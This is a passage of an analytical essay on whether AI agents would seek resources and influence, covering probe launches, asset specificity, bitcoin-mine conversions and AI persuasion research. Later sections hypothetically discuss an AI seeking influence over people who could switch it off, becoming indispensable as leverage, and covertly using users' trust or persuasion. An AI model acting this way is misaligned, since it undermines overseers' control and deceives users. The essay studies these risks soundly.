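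An agent that cares about particular people has less time. Bostrom considers someone who wants to benefit existing people and sees no loss in others never being born. That person has to weigh safety against speed, because people alive today could die of old age before the benefits arrive.

### What it takes to launch the probes

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, estimate the energy and material needed to send a self-copying probe to every galaxy within range. They wanted to show that the absence of visible aliens is even more puzzling than people had thought. Their plan has three stages:

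1. Machines on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to mine the planet. They turn half of its material into mirrors orbiting the Sun. Each batch of mirrors powers more mining, so they take the whole planet apart in 31 years.
2. The mirrors, which deliver a third of the Sun's output as usable power, drive launchers that fire probes directly at their target galaxies.
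3. Each probe coasts for millions or billions of years, slows down with a rocket, lands on a planet or asteroid and builds copies of itself.

The payload is a 30-gram machine that can copy itself and contains an AI. Nearly all the rest of the launch mass is for slowing down.

| Rocket | Launch mass | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies in range | Launch time at full power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
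| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The six hours in the paper's title apply to the fusion design. The totals are lower than Ord's partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies and partly because a coasting probe loses speed as space expands.

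Nobody knows how to build the 30-gram machine. Armstrong and Sandberg also consider a payload of 500 tonnes, based on a probe that Freitas designed in 1980. With rockets, the launches would then take between 938 and 11,400 years. Even if they took 11,400 years, an agent would lose only about two millionths of the reachable galaxies.

They think their weakest assumptions are the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies, since a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram could destroy a probe at 99% of light speed. They would send 40 antimatter probes to each galaxy so that one could be expected to arrive, but only two if the probes were of a slower kind. If there were ten times as much dangerous dust, they say, leaving the Local Group would become problematic. More dust would rule out the fastest probes long before the others, though, because at that level their formula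 requires about 700 trillion antimatter probes for each of the most distant galaxies, but at most about 1,000 of the slower designs.

The plan's energy needs are small only for an agent that already has the mirrors. Sending two fission probes to a single galaxy takes about 2 × 10²¹ joules, more than three years of the world's present energy use. An AI system that depended on today's power stations would have many better uses for the electricity.

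### Impatient agents

In a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that an agent need not stop expanding because it discounts the future exponentially, valuing a benefit less by a fixed percentage for each year it has to wait. The volume that probes can settle grows much more slowly than an exponential, so the discounted benefit of a later launch eventually shrinks, but discounting also shrinks the present value of the resources it uses.

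Let r be the discount rate, t the launch date, L the length of the journey, V the value of the resources on arrival and C the cost of the launch. The present value of the launch is

e^(−rt) × (V e^(−rL) − C)

Postponing the launch shrinks the first factor but never makes it negative, so a launch that is worth making now will still be worth making at any later date.

The argument is correct, but the length of the journey still matters. Bostrom mentions in passing that the two sides differ by a constant factor, which here is e^(−rL). Suppose an agent wants energy, discounts at 1% a year, and could capture all the light of a galaxy like the Milky Way (4 × 10³⁷ watts) as soon as its probe arrived. The discounted value of that energy would exceed the energy spent on two fission probes only if the journey took less than about 6,000 years. At half the speed of light, the trip to Andromeda, the nearest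 large galaxy, takes 5 million years, so the agent would go only if its discount rate were below about 0.0013% a year.

The same agent could still spread through the Milky Way. Neighbouring stars are often only a decade or so of travel apart at that speed, and each settled star could supply the resources for the next launch. Discounting can therefore confine an agent to one galaxy without setting a date at which its expansion ends.

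### Deadlines, fixed places and bounded aims

For some goals, nearly all of the reachable universe is useless. Suppose an agent on Earth wants to know as many digits of pi as possible by the year 2100. Anything it sends out has to reach its destination and report back within about 74 years, which rules out everything more than 37 light years away and leaves a few hundred stars. The agent also has much more reason to hurry than one with no deadline, because a year's delay uses up over 1% of its remaining time.

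A goal tied to one place imposes a similar restriction even without a deadline. An agent protecting one planet might want the results of distant research or extra material for its defences, but these have to come back across expanding space. Ord calculates that a signal can travel out and back only if its destination is within 8.2 billion light years, half the distance to the event horizon. About seven eighths of the volume inside the horizon is therefore of no use to the agent.

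Moving matter is harder still. Hooper (2018), in *Life Versus Dark Energy*, proposes that an advanced civilisation would enclose stars in structures that collect their light and use the energy to move them home before cosmic expansion carries them out of reach. Stars between 0.2 and 1 times the Sun's mass would suit this best, because heavier ones would mostly burn out on the way and lighter ones are too dim to accelerate fast enough. A civilisation that set out today at a tenth of the speed of light could gather such stars from up to about 160 million light years away. In 30 billion years, the Local Group would have several thousand times as much starlight as it would otherwise.

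Hooper assumes that nearly all the energy in a star's light could be used to move the star, but doesn't specify how. A star like the Sun would then reach 1.2% of the speed of light in a billion years. If mirrors reflected its light in one direction instead, it would reach less than a hundredth of that speed. Even at the higher speed, an agent could gather stars from only about a millionth of the volume inside the cosmic event horizon. An agent that doesn't care where its paperclips are can therefore use far more of the universe than one that wants them all in one pile.

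Diminishing returns also make delay matter less. An agent that values each doubling of its resources equally would lose only a little over two doublings by waiting 10 billion years, even though 80% of the galaxies reachable now would be out of reach by then. An agent that needs no more than a few galaxies to achieve its aim would lose nothing, because the Local Group will remain within reach.

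## Resources tied to particular uses

A serious objection to the claim that resources serve almost any goal is that what an agent needs depends largely on what it is trying to do. Energy, materials and money achieve little until somebody turns them into equipment and skills, and the equipment that does a job best can often do little else. For example, an agent that plans to settle distant galaxies needs launchers for its probes, while an agent that wants to compute as many digits of pi as possible by 2100 has no use for them, although both need electricity. Most equipment in a modern economy is specialized, like the launcher.

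According to the objection, electricity is a general resource, but it is useful only in combination with something specific. A baker with unlimited electricity and no oven can't bake bread. If a hundred agents each want to make a different product, and each product requires a different machine, we can be confident that all of them will want electricity, but we have only a 1 in 100 chance of guessing which machine a particular agent will buy.

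### Value lost in the next best use

Asset specificity, the loss of value when an asset moves to the next best use or user, is easiest to compare as a share:

Specificity = (V₁ − V₂) / V₁

where V₁ is the asset's value in its present use and V₂ its value in the next best use, after the cost of moving it. Take a press that stamps car doors and is worth £100,000 to the factory that owns it. If the best outside offer is £30,000 and removal costs £5,000, V₂ is £25,000 and the specificity is 75%. The factory's delivery van might be worth £20,000 to the factory and £18,000 to anyone else, which gives a specificity of 10%.

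Economists can seldom observe V₁, so they usually compare the resale price with the cost of replacing the asset. A low resale price can reflect a slump in demand as well as specificity. If a new press costs £80,000, the factory recovers 31% of that by selling the old one for £25,000. If people stop buying the car, the press may be worth only £25,000 to its owner as well. Its specificity is then zero, but the factory still recovers only 31% of the replacement cost.

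The American economist Oliver Williamson distinguished four kinds of specificity:

- **Site specificity:** the asset is expensive to move once it is in place, like a power station beside a coal mine.
- **Physical asset specificity:** the asset's design suits one product, like the door press.
- **Human asset specificity:** a worker's knowledge is useful mainly in one job, like an engineer's familiarity with the faults of one old machine.
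- **Dedicated assets:** a supplier buys ordinary equipment to serve one large customer, and has far too much of it if the customer leaves.

Ludwig Lachmann, an economist of the Austrian school, argued more broadly in 1956 that capital is a structure of unlike goods, which owners combine according to their plans, rather than a quantity of one substance. Each good has a limited range of uses, and its value depends on the goods it is used with. If a fishing company's cold store burns down, for example, the catch spoils, and another boat would not help. When a plan fails, the owner has to regroup the remaining goods, and some may have no use in the new plan.

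Lachmann's view weakens the idea that an agent always gains from having more resources.

### What closed factories and bankrupt firms recovered

Ramey and Shapiro (2001), in *Displaced Capital*, measured these losses by following the equipment of three large aerospace plants in southern California that shut down in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended and military demand collapsed. The plants sold everything, so the results don't depend on owners choosing to get rid of their worst machines. The sales raised $18.7 million from over 1,000 buyers. For 127 of the more valuable items from one plant, Ramey and Shapiro also knew the original price, which they adjusted for inflation and age.

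On average, the equipment sold for 28 cents per dollar of replacement cost. The loss was larger for more specialised machines. By their estimates, these are the prices that equipment bought new for $100,000 would fetch if its owner had to resell it immediately:

| Equipment | Resale price |
|---|---|
| Forklifts | $59,000 |
| Machine tools | $38,000 |
| Profilers (very large machines for cutting wings and fuselages) | $17,000 |

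Other aerospace firms bought about a quarter of the equipment by value, which is roughly 30 times their share of American spending on new equipment. The other three quarters left the industry, often because a buyer wanted only some of a machine's features. One company bought an aerospace wind tunnel that could produce winds of 270 miles an hour and rented it to bicycle helmet designers and architects. Most of these customers needed only low speeds, so the high top speed, the tunnel's most expensive feature, was worth nothing to them.

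The 28-cent figure includes the effects of the slump and of hurried sales. The gap between what aerospace buyers and outsiders paid for comparable equipment is a better guide to specificity alone. Aerospace buyers paid about 40% more overall, and about twice as much for the newest machine tools. Ramey and Shapiro regard these gaps as lower bounds, because aerospace firms had little work at the time and would normally have valued the machines more.

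Speed also affected the price. The plant with plenty of cash spent four months looking for suitable buyers before holding an auction, and equipment sold in those months fetched 55% more than equipment sold at the auction. The plant sold 32% of its equipment by value to aerospace firms, compared with less than 5% for a heavily indebted plant that went straight to auction.

Workers appear to have lost much less of their value than machines did when moving to new uses. Ramey and Shapiro cite a study of Californian aerospace workers who left their firms and remained employed in the state. Their wages fell by an average of 4% to 5%, although a quarter lost at least 15%. The researchers couldn't follow workers who left the state.

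Aircraft are a counter-example. In data on 391 aircraft sales by airlines during a period of growth, prices fell with age but showed no clear loss beyond that. An airliner is almost interchangeable among airlines, but it is still specific to flying, and turning one into a restaurant would waste most of its value.

Evidence from other industries suggests that the aerospace plants were not unusual. In *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms*, Kermani and Ma collected estimates from about 400 American bankruptcies filed between 2000 and 2018. The law required these firms to report what their assets would fetch in a liquidation, and specialist appraisers usually supplied the figures, assuming the sale would take six months to a year. In the average industry, buildings and equipment would fetch 35% of their book value, which is their cost minus depreciation. The figure was 62% in transport services,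 where much of the equipment can be driven to a buyer.

An asset's resale value depends heavily on its form. Car dealers' stock would fetch 88% of its book value, while their buildings and equipment would fetch only 4%, because any dealer can sell a car but few can use another dealer's showroom fittings. Restaurants' stock, which is mostly fresh food, would fetch 15%.

Kermani and Ma traced these differences to attributes of the assets. Recovery was lower for buildings and equipment that were expensive to transport, took a lot of design work, or wore out quickly. Together these traits explained nearly 40% of the variation between industries. Their estimates imply that equipment with no transport costs, customisation or depreciation would fetch about its full book value.

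They also compared what whole firms were worth in pieces and in operation. The pieces were worth about half as much as the working business for the median bankrupt firm, and a third as much for the median listed firm. We would expect this if Lachmann is right, although the value of a working business also includes its staff and organisation, which a liquidator can't sell.

Rules can tie a resource to particular uses even when its physical design does not. A warehouse that could be converted into a shop is still specific to storage if the law forbids shops there. Benmelech, Garmaise and Moskowitz, in *Do Liquidation Values Affect Financial Contracts?*, compared commercial properties in the same neighbourhoods that were zoned for wider or narrower ranges of use. Owners of the more flexible properties could borrow more, and at lower interest rates, than owners of less flexible properties with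 the same current value.

### Bitcoin mines turned into AI data centres

Bitcoin miners are now converting sites to AI use on a large scale, and their accounts show which assets can be reused. Miners need a great deal of electricity to run their single-purpose chips. AI companies need similar amounts and don't want to wait years for new grid connections. When the AI cloud company CoreWeave bid $9 billion for the miner Core Scientific, Fortune's *CoreWeave's $9 billion acquisition of Core Scientific gives an AI roadmap* (2025) quoted an analyst as saying, "The only place where you can get power and size is the miners." A year later, the developer AiOnX paid $500 million for a major stake in another miner, Genesis Digital Assets, and planned to convert its sites (Amir, *TechRadar*, 2026).

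IREN, which has mining sites in Texas and British Columbia, is well into its own conversion. In the first quarter of 2026, it earned $111.2 million from bitcoin and $33.6 million from AI customers. In the second quarter, the bitcoin figure had fallen to $66.7 million and the AI figure had risen to $70.5 million, according to the results IREN (2026) published that August.

| Part of the site | What happened to it |
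|---|---|
| Land and grid connection | IREN kept them |
| Electrical equipment | IREN reused much of it, but wrote off some that the conversion displaced |
| Buildings | IREN reused the shells of some data centres and put up new ones |
| Cooling | Some AI chips can use air cooling, but others need new liquid cooling |
| Mining machines | IREN retired them or put them up for sale |

The cooling a data centre needs depends on which AI chips the customer wants. In May, IREN (2026) announced a five-year, $3.4 billion contract with Nvidia for air-cooled chips, which will go into 60 megawatts of existing data centres at Childress, Texas. It is also building four new 50-megawatt liquid-cooled units there for Microsoft. Each rack of chips in these units gives off about 100 kilowatts of heat, which is very hard to remove with air alone. IREN also plans new liquid-cooled installations at three of its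 Canadian sites in 2027, to use spare power there.

The mining machines account for most of the loss. In the year to June 2026, IREN wrote down its assets by $638.8 million, mainly because it was decommissioning mining hardware. The write-down equalled a third of the book value of all its property and equipment a year earlier. The assets it had put up for sale lost a further $110.6 million in value, and it received only $23.8 million from selling property and equipment. The Energy Mag's *IREN Shares Jump 16% as Bitcoin Mining Retreat Fuels AI Expansion* (2026) reports that $140.4 million of the year's write-downs came in the first quarter and covered displaced electrical equipment as well as miners, and that about 5,800 miners were then awaiting sale. It also reports that management attributed the year's write-downs mainly to retiring older machines so that AI chips could use the electrical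 infrastructure and building shells.

These losses measure specificity only roughly, because the price of bitcoin had fallen and the machines would have lost value even if IREN had carried on mining. But falling prices can't fully explain such conversions. According to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Reports Q4 2025 Net Income of $216 Million*, Core Scientific mined 57% less bitcoin in the last quarter of 2025 than a year before, although the average price was 20% higher. By then it had brought roughly 350 megawatts into operation for CoreWeave.

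The case also shows that an asset can be specific in one way and general in another. Nobody can move a grid connection out of Texas, but anyone who needs a lot of power there can use it. A mining machine can be moved to anywhere with electricity, but it does only one job. The connection kept its value because the new use also needed a lot of power. A company opening a hospital would have gained much less from a remote site with that much power.

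The conversion has created new specific assets. Liquid-cooled halls are much better suited to dense racks of AI chips than to most other uses. IREN also risks holding dedicated assets if it buys chips for one customer who then leaves. Its recent customers have reduced that risk by agreeing to pay 45% to 55% of the chips' cost in advance.

### Whether technology and trade make equipment more general

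Defenders of the argument about AI can reply that specificity results from current conditions. Growing markets make it easier for sellers to find a buyer who wants exactly what they have, and better technology lets one machine do more jobs. Ramey and Shapiro point out that a wind tunnel would be worth much more to outsiders if someone could take it apart at no cost and turn the pieces into another machine. An agent with molecular manufacturing might be able to do almost that, limited by the elements in the tunnel, and so lose much less than the sellers at the aerospace auctions did.

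This reply is convincing for very advanced technology, but it has less support over the range we can observe. Kermani and Ma find that when an industry's sales growth is 10 percentage points higher, its assets fetch only 1.5 percentage points more. The effect can be larger in bad conditions. According to *Does Industry-Wide Distress Affect Defaulted Firms?*, creditors recover less from a failed firm when its whole industry is in trouble, particularly if other industries can't easily use its assets. For example, the natural buyers of a profiler are other aircraft makers, which in a downturn are short of money at the same time as the seller.

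Kermani and Ma also estimate that the assets of listed American firms would have fetched about as large a share of their value in 2016 as in 1990. But they apply the same recovery rate to each type of asset in both years, so their comparison can detect changes in the mix of assets but not in how specific each type is. Intangible assets, such as patents and customer data, grew from 6% to 26% of firms' book assets over the period. In *Intangible Asset Specificity*, Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026) argue that Kermani and Ma's recovery rates for these assets are too high, because they include the proceeds of assets that never appeared on the balance sheet. If they are right, firms' assets may have become harder to redeploy.

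There is also reason to expect specialised equipment to persist however large markets become. Adam Smith observed in 1776 that the extent of the market limits the division of labour. It also limits the specialisation of machines, because a machine that only drills chair legs, like a chip built for one calculation, pays for itself only if it has a lot of work to do. A larger market makes a given machine easier to resell, but it also encourages owners to buy more specialised machines.

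Owners can pay for flexibility, and sometimes do. Staff at a car plant told Ramey and Shapiro that it had paid an extra 10% to 15% for machine tools that it could easily reconfigure. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the owner is to need the change. Consider an ordinary tool that costs $100,000 and resells for $38,000, so that replacing it with another costs $62,000. A flexible version costs $12,000 more, and reconfiguring it costs $10,000. If p is the probability that the owner will have to switch, the flexible tool is cheaper on average when

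12,000 + 10,000p < 62,000p

or when p is above about 23%. An owner with a settled plan should buy the ordinary tool.

The same calculation applies to an AI system. A system with a fixed final goal will never need to re-equip for a different one, so it has one fewer reason than a person or company to value flexibility. It may still be unsure how to achieve its goal or what its rivals will do, and both are reasons to avoid committing to specialized equipment. As it resolves those uncertainties, specialized equipment becomes the better choice.

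If an agent could rebuild a machine in an hour with few resources, it would have no reason to use extra resources on a flexible one. It could make the best tool for each task and then recycle it. Agents with different goals would own very different equipment at any moment, but each could easily convert its equipment into what another had, so specificity in the economic sense would be low.

### What we could still predict about an agent's holdings

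The objection limits what we can predict an agent would seek. If we don't know an agent's goal, we can reasonably expect it to want inputs used in many kinds of production, such as electricity, sites with good connections, and money where there is something to buy, but we can't infer that it would want wind tunnels or mining chips. We also can't assume that it would want more of every shared input, because an agent with idle machines and no power needs power, not more machines.

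Agents with different goals should look most alike before they have committed to a method. Kermani and Ma find that uncertainty discourages firms from investing, and that the effect is stronger when their equipment would sell for little. By their estimates, the effect would disappear if firms could recover the equipment's full value. An AI system that expected large losses on resale would have a similar reason to wait before investing. Afterward, it would mainly seek whatever complemented the equipment it already had, so we would have to know what that equipment was to predict what it would seek.

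An agent that is still unsure of its plans also has reason to hold its wealth in a form it can redirect. It might rent computers instead of buying them, or pay for the right to use a site later. We might therefore see few physical signs that it was gathering resources, even if it controlled a great deal.

But the objection doesn't show that agents would want fewer resources in total. The paperclip maker needs wire mills that nobody else wants, but those mills still require steel and electricity that many others could use. An agent may even need more new materials when its equipment is specialized, because it has to replace what it can't convert. IREN, for example, spent $1.3 billion on computer hardware in the year it was retiring its mining machines.

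## Whether influence carries over from one purpose to another

Influence is the ability to change what others do. Unlike a used factory press, it has no resale price. The political scientist David Baldwin (1979), in *Power Analysis and World Politics*, uses "influence" interchangeably with "power" for any case in which A gets B to do something that B would not otherwise do. Influence is narrower than power in Tarsney's sense, which is a wide choice of possible outcomes. A hermit with a good axe and a full larder has some power in Tarsney's sense but no influence.

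Some sources of influence carry over to new purposes better than others. Suppose Ruth, the chief engineer of a town's waterworks, wants the council to replace an old water main, and later wants it to abolish a parking charge.

| Source of influence | Replacing the water main | Abolishing the parking charge |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | She shows the council her test results | She needs new evidence about parking |
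| Reputation | Her earlier warnings proved right | Those warnings were about pipes, so they count for little |
| Office | She can order her staff to start digging | She has no authority over parking |
| Threat | She says she will resign | She can say the same again |
| Dependence | Nobody else knows where the valves are | The council still needs her |

Threats and dependence carry over best, because they work through what the council would lose, whatever Ruth is asking for. If losing her would cost the town £50,000 and abolishing the parking charge would cost £20,000, the council should give way once it thinks she is more than 40% likely to resign over it, though it may well doubt that she would. It should also refuse once her demands add up to more than £50,000, because the town would then be better off without her. Her leverage works only on the council, and she loses it when somebody else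 learns where the valves are.

### Whether power works like money

In the 1960s the American sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that power and influence circulate in a society much as money does. *The Concept of Influence* describes influence as a general medium of persuasion, which lets someone convince people without giving them specific information. On this view, people accept a trusted person's word as a shopkeeper accepts a banknote, without checking what backs it. The British sociologist John Scott (2020) writes that Parsons identified four such media (money, political power, influence and commitments to shared values), but calls the scheme incomplete and inconsistent.

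Dwight Eisenhower's career is a good case for Parsons. Eisenhower commanded the Allied forces in western Europe in the Second World War and had never held elected office before winning the American presidency in 1952. His reputation as a general clearly helped him in politics. But voters could reasonably take his running of a wartime alliance as evidence that he could run a country, and it would have been poor evidence about whether a new drug was safe. His reputation also differed from money in that he still had it after using it. Nor could he hand it over to someone else, as he could a dollar, which would have been worth as much to his vice-president, Richard Nixon, as to him. He backed Nixon for president in 1960 and Nixon lost, although one narrow defeat proves little.

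François Chazel (1964), in *Réflexions sur la conception parsonienne du pouvoir et de l'influence*, objected that power rests on control of force and exists before any law recognises it. In his view, money is an instrument people use to deal with one another, while power places one person above another.

Baldwin objects that politics has no equivalent of money. The owner of an oilfield can easily sell it and buy a factory, but a country that can deter a nuclear attack can't easily convert that ability into leadership of the developing world. Some resources even become liabilities when the purpose changes. A candidate for mayor of New Haven, for example, would lose by threatening voters with nuclear attack.

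Baldwin argues that apparently powerful countries often fail, as the United States did in Vietnam, because their resources are suited to a different purpose. He says such a country "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". Commentators usually blame a lack of skill or will, but he thinks this excuse is too easy, because it can be used to defend any mistaken estimate of a country's power.

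One of Baldwin's examples is that having nuclear weapons hinders a country that wants one of its citizens to become Secretary-General of the United Nations. All nine people who had held the office by 2026 came from countries without nuclear weapons, which fits his claim, but the weapons may not be the reason. The five permanent members of the Security Council all have them, and by custom none of the five fills the post. Each can veto any candidate, so they have great influence over who gets the job, even though their own citizens have almost no chance of getting it. This supports Baldwin's general point better than it supports his explanation of the example.

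He accepts that some resources are more widely useful than others, and would expect money, time, information and a reputation for credible threats and promises to rank high and hula hoops low. But he thinks no political resource is nearly as widely useful as money, and recommends assuming that each is specific to its situation until somebody shows otherwise.

His comparison with savings matters for whether an agent should gather influence before it knows what it will need. Someone who saves for a financial disaster can use the same money to pay a small bill. Political preparations don't carry over this way. Weapons suited to striking first in a nuclear war can make a country worse at deterring one, because they give a frightened rival a reason to attack before the country can use them. An agent that built up influence for the worst case could therefore be less able to deal with more likely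 situations.

Robert Art argued in *American foreign policy and the fungibility of force* (1996) that military power is useful for many purposes besides fighting, partly because security shapes countries' economic relations and partly because a country can make its protection conditional on concessions on other issues.

In the 1960s, the United States kept troops in West Germany to defend it against the Soviet Union, and wanted its allies to stop exchanging dollars for American gold. In 1967, during negotiations over the cost of the troops, West Germany's central bank promised in writing to keep holding its dollars. Military protection had helped obtain a monetary concession, as Art would expect. But American military power did not secure the same concession from France, which exchanged large amounts of dollars for gold in the same years, left NATO's military command and told American troops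 to leave.

Baldwin's account of dependence explains the difference. He measures a country's dependence on something by what it would have to give up to go without it. West Germany could not easily do without American troops, while France could do without them on its own soil, partly because the troops in West Germany also protected France. American military power therefore gave influence over monetary matters, but only with an ally that needed the troops.

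Baldwin replied to Art in *Force, fungibility, and influence* (1999), and Art answered in the same issue with *Force and fungibility reconsidered*. Baldwin has argued elsewhere that rich people can buy more than poor people although their dollars are no more fungible, and that force likewise isn't fungible just because a strong army can achieve many things. He is right about the definition. But to predict what an agent will seek, it may be enough to know that a very large amount of some resource gets results in many different situations. The Rising Powers Initiative, a research project, summarises a reply to the political scientist Daniel Drezner that lists foreign investment, a global reserve currency and bargaining leverage among the benefits of military primacy. The United States also had the world's largest economy, so it is hard to tell how much its military contributed to these benefits.

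### Exchanges that societies block

Some kinds of influence don't carry over because people have deliberately prevented them from doing so. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the American political theorist Michael Walzer calls such prohibitions blocked exchanges. His list of things that money should not buy includes votes, public offices, verdicts and exemption from military service. He argues that a society's shared understanding of each good determines the proper reasons for giving it to someone. Public office should go to qualified candidates, for example, and medical care to the sick. Walzer accepts that a rich person may own a bigger boat than her neighbours, but he wants to stop people who have a great deal of one good from using it to get all the others.

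One of his examples is an 1863 American law that let men drafted into the Civil War pay $300 to avoid serving. Many who couldn't afford this were furious, and riots followed in New York.

Blocks on public office work in both directions. A citizen may not buy a judge's verdict, and the judge, who has great influence in her courtroom, may not use her position to get a cheaper house. The secret ballot makes the block on buying votes effective. When people voted in public, a buyer could watch them and pay afterwards. Once they voted in private, a seller could take the money and vote as she liked, so buying votes became a poor investment.

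These blocks are incomplete, since companies lawfully hire lobbyists and donate to campaigns, and some officials take bribes. A blocked exchange is therefore often still possible, but at a poor and risky rate that depends on how well the rules are enforced.

Someone who is trusted can also lose that trust by using it for a new purpose. People may take a chatbot's advice because they assume it has no stake in their decision. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested what happens when people learn that a chatbot intends to persuade them. The disclosure weakened the chatbot's effect on all 60 British policy issues in the study, by an estimated 2 points or more on each. The researchers had chosen issues on which AI had already proved persuasive, so the result may not apply to every subject. Still, an AI system that used its users' trust for another purpose would have a reason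 to hide this, and would risk losing their trust if they found out.

### What AI persuasion has achieved

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still changed opinions more than any group of human persuaders did.

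| Human persuaders | Points of opinion change | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI models' advantage came from supplying more information. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and their lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

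In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by about 7 pence over the control group, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

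These participants had agreed to have a conversation about politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary chatbot use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot for eight weeks that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

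Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. (The 21 points are a change in how many people would support a policy, so they aren't comparable with Hackenburg and colleagues' points on a 100-point scale.) The gap may be partly because people seldom bring up economic policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

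Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is useful, but small given that AI produces arguments almost for free. Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that there is no evidence of such persuasion outside studies, although a successful covert campaign would be hard to detect.

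Persuasive skill and an audience are complements, like a baker's electricity and oven, because each is of little use without the other. A persuasive AI system would have the audience it needed if a minister already consulted it every morning, but it would get little from its skill if it had to find strangers willing to talk about tax policy.

### Turning influence to a new end

An AI system can easily use its persuasive skill for a different purpose. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the models to argue either for or against the theory and allowed them to lie. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the theory, and people who heard the case for it trusted AI more afterward than those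 who heard the case against it.

Developers can restrict this flexibility. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to try. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that companies could themselves gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

Opinions that an AI system has already changed are much harder to use for another purpose. Someone it has convinced that rent controls help tenants is no more likely to support a new airport. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that AI became much less effective at reducing belief in conspiracies when it had to argue without facts, but that making its replies about half as long, which cut the number of claims by a third, had no detectable effect. The facts that refute one conspiracy theory seldom help refute another, so the system needs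 new evidence for each one.

Changing one attitude may not change even closely related ones. Argyle and colleagues (2025) used AI to make people's political views more moderate, but the messages had weaker and less consistent effects on the democratic reciprocity that people granted their opponents. Hackenburg and colleagues' donation experiment provides a still closer test. When the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, they detected no remaining effect from either AI or the canvassers.

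This makes persuasion a poor way to build up influence for later use. An agent can spend money left over from one project on the next, but it usually has to persuade people afresh each time. Even without knowing an AI system's goals, we might expect it to value persuasive skill, access to decision-makers, and being hard to do without. A company that let the system run its payroll, stock control and customer service would be in much the same position as Ruth's council, unless it could quickly switch to a competitor.

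Influence over people is useful only while their choices matter, just as money is useful only where there are sellers. An AI system that needs people to run power stations, approve its budget or refrain from switching it off has good reason to seek influence over them. If it could do everything with its own machines and nobody could stop it, people's choices would not affect most goals it might have, and it could let its influence lapse. It would still need influence if its goal were about those choices, such as having people sincerely admire it.

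No human ruler has ever been able to do without other people. Even a dictator needs soldiers to obey orders and officials to collect taxes, and falls if enough of them stop. Because political history includes only agents who needed other people, it makes influence seem more universally useful than it would be to an agent that didn't need them.

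## How readily money buys compute, energy and physical capacity

An agent that can't persuade people to help it can often pay them instead. Money is the most fungible resource in a market economy, partly because the law protects people who accept it in good faith. In *Miller v Race*, an English case from 1758, a robber stole a banknote from the mail, and an innkeeper later accepted it in good faith. The court ruled that the Bank of England had to pay the innkeeper. The owner of a stolen horse, by contrast, can usually reclaim it from an honest buyer. If the same rule applied to banknotes, shopkeepers would have to ask where every customer's money came from.

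Money is less reliably useful for almost any goal, because it depends on willing sellers. If a seller will deliver later, the agent also needs a contract that a court will enforce. The goods must also exist, or someone must be able to make them in time. Suppose 80 people want to leave an island on the last ferry, which has 50 seats. An extra £100 might get any one of them aboard, but if everyone had an extra £100, the fare would rise and 30 people would still be left behind.

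Even with an enforceable contract, a buyer can't get what the seller doesn't have. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (International Energy Agency, 2026) describes a recent case. Before the 2026 war in the Middle East, Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium, which chip factories need for cooling and can't replace. Strikes on Qatar's plants forced the state producer to declare force majeure, which excuses a seller when events outside its control prevent delivery. Chip makers with valid contracts and plenty of money had to draw on their stocks and on other suppliers.

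### The price of a one-gigawatt data centre

Quartz (2026) reported in May that Epoch AI, a research institute, expected five AI data centres of at least one gigawatt each to come online during the year. A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant.

The IEA puts the cost of a cutting-edge AI data centre at $40 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, five to ten times that of a nuclear power plant with the same capacity. Two other estimates break down the cost. The research firm Bernstein's estimate, in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), is for Nvidia's GB200 chips. A 2026 estimate from Foxconn, which assembles servers, is for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips. Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that this estimate includes up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each.

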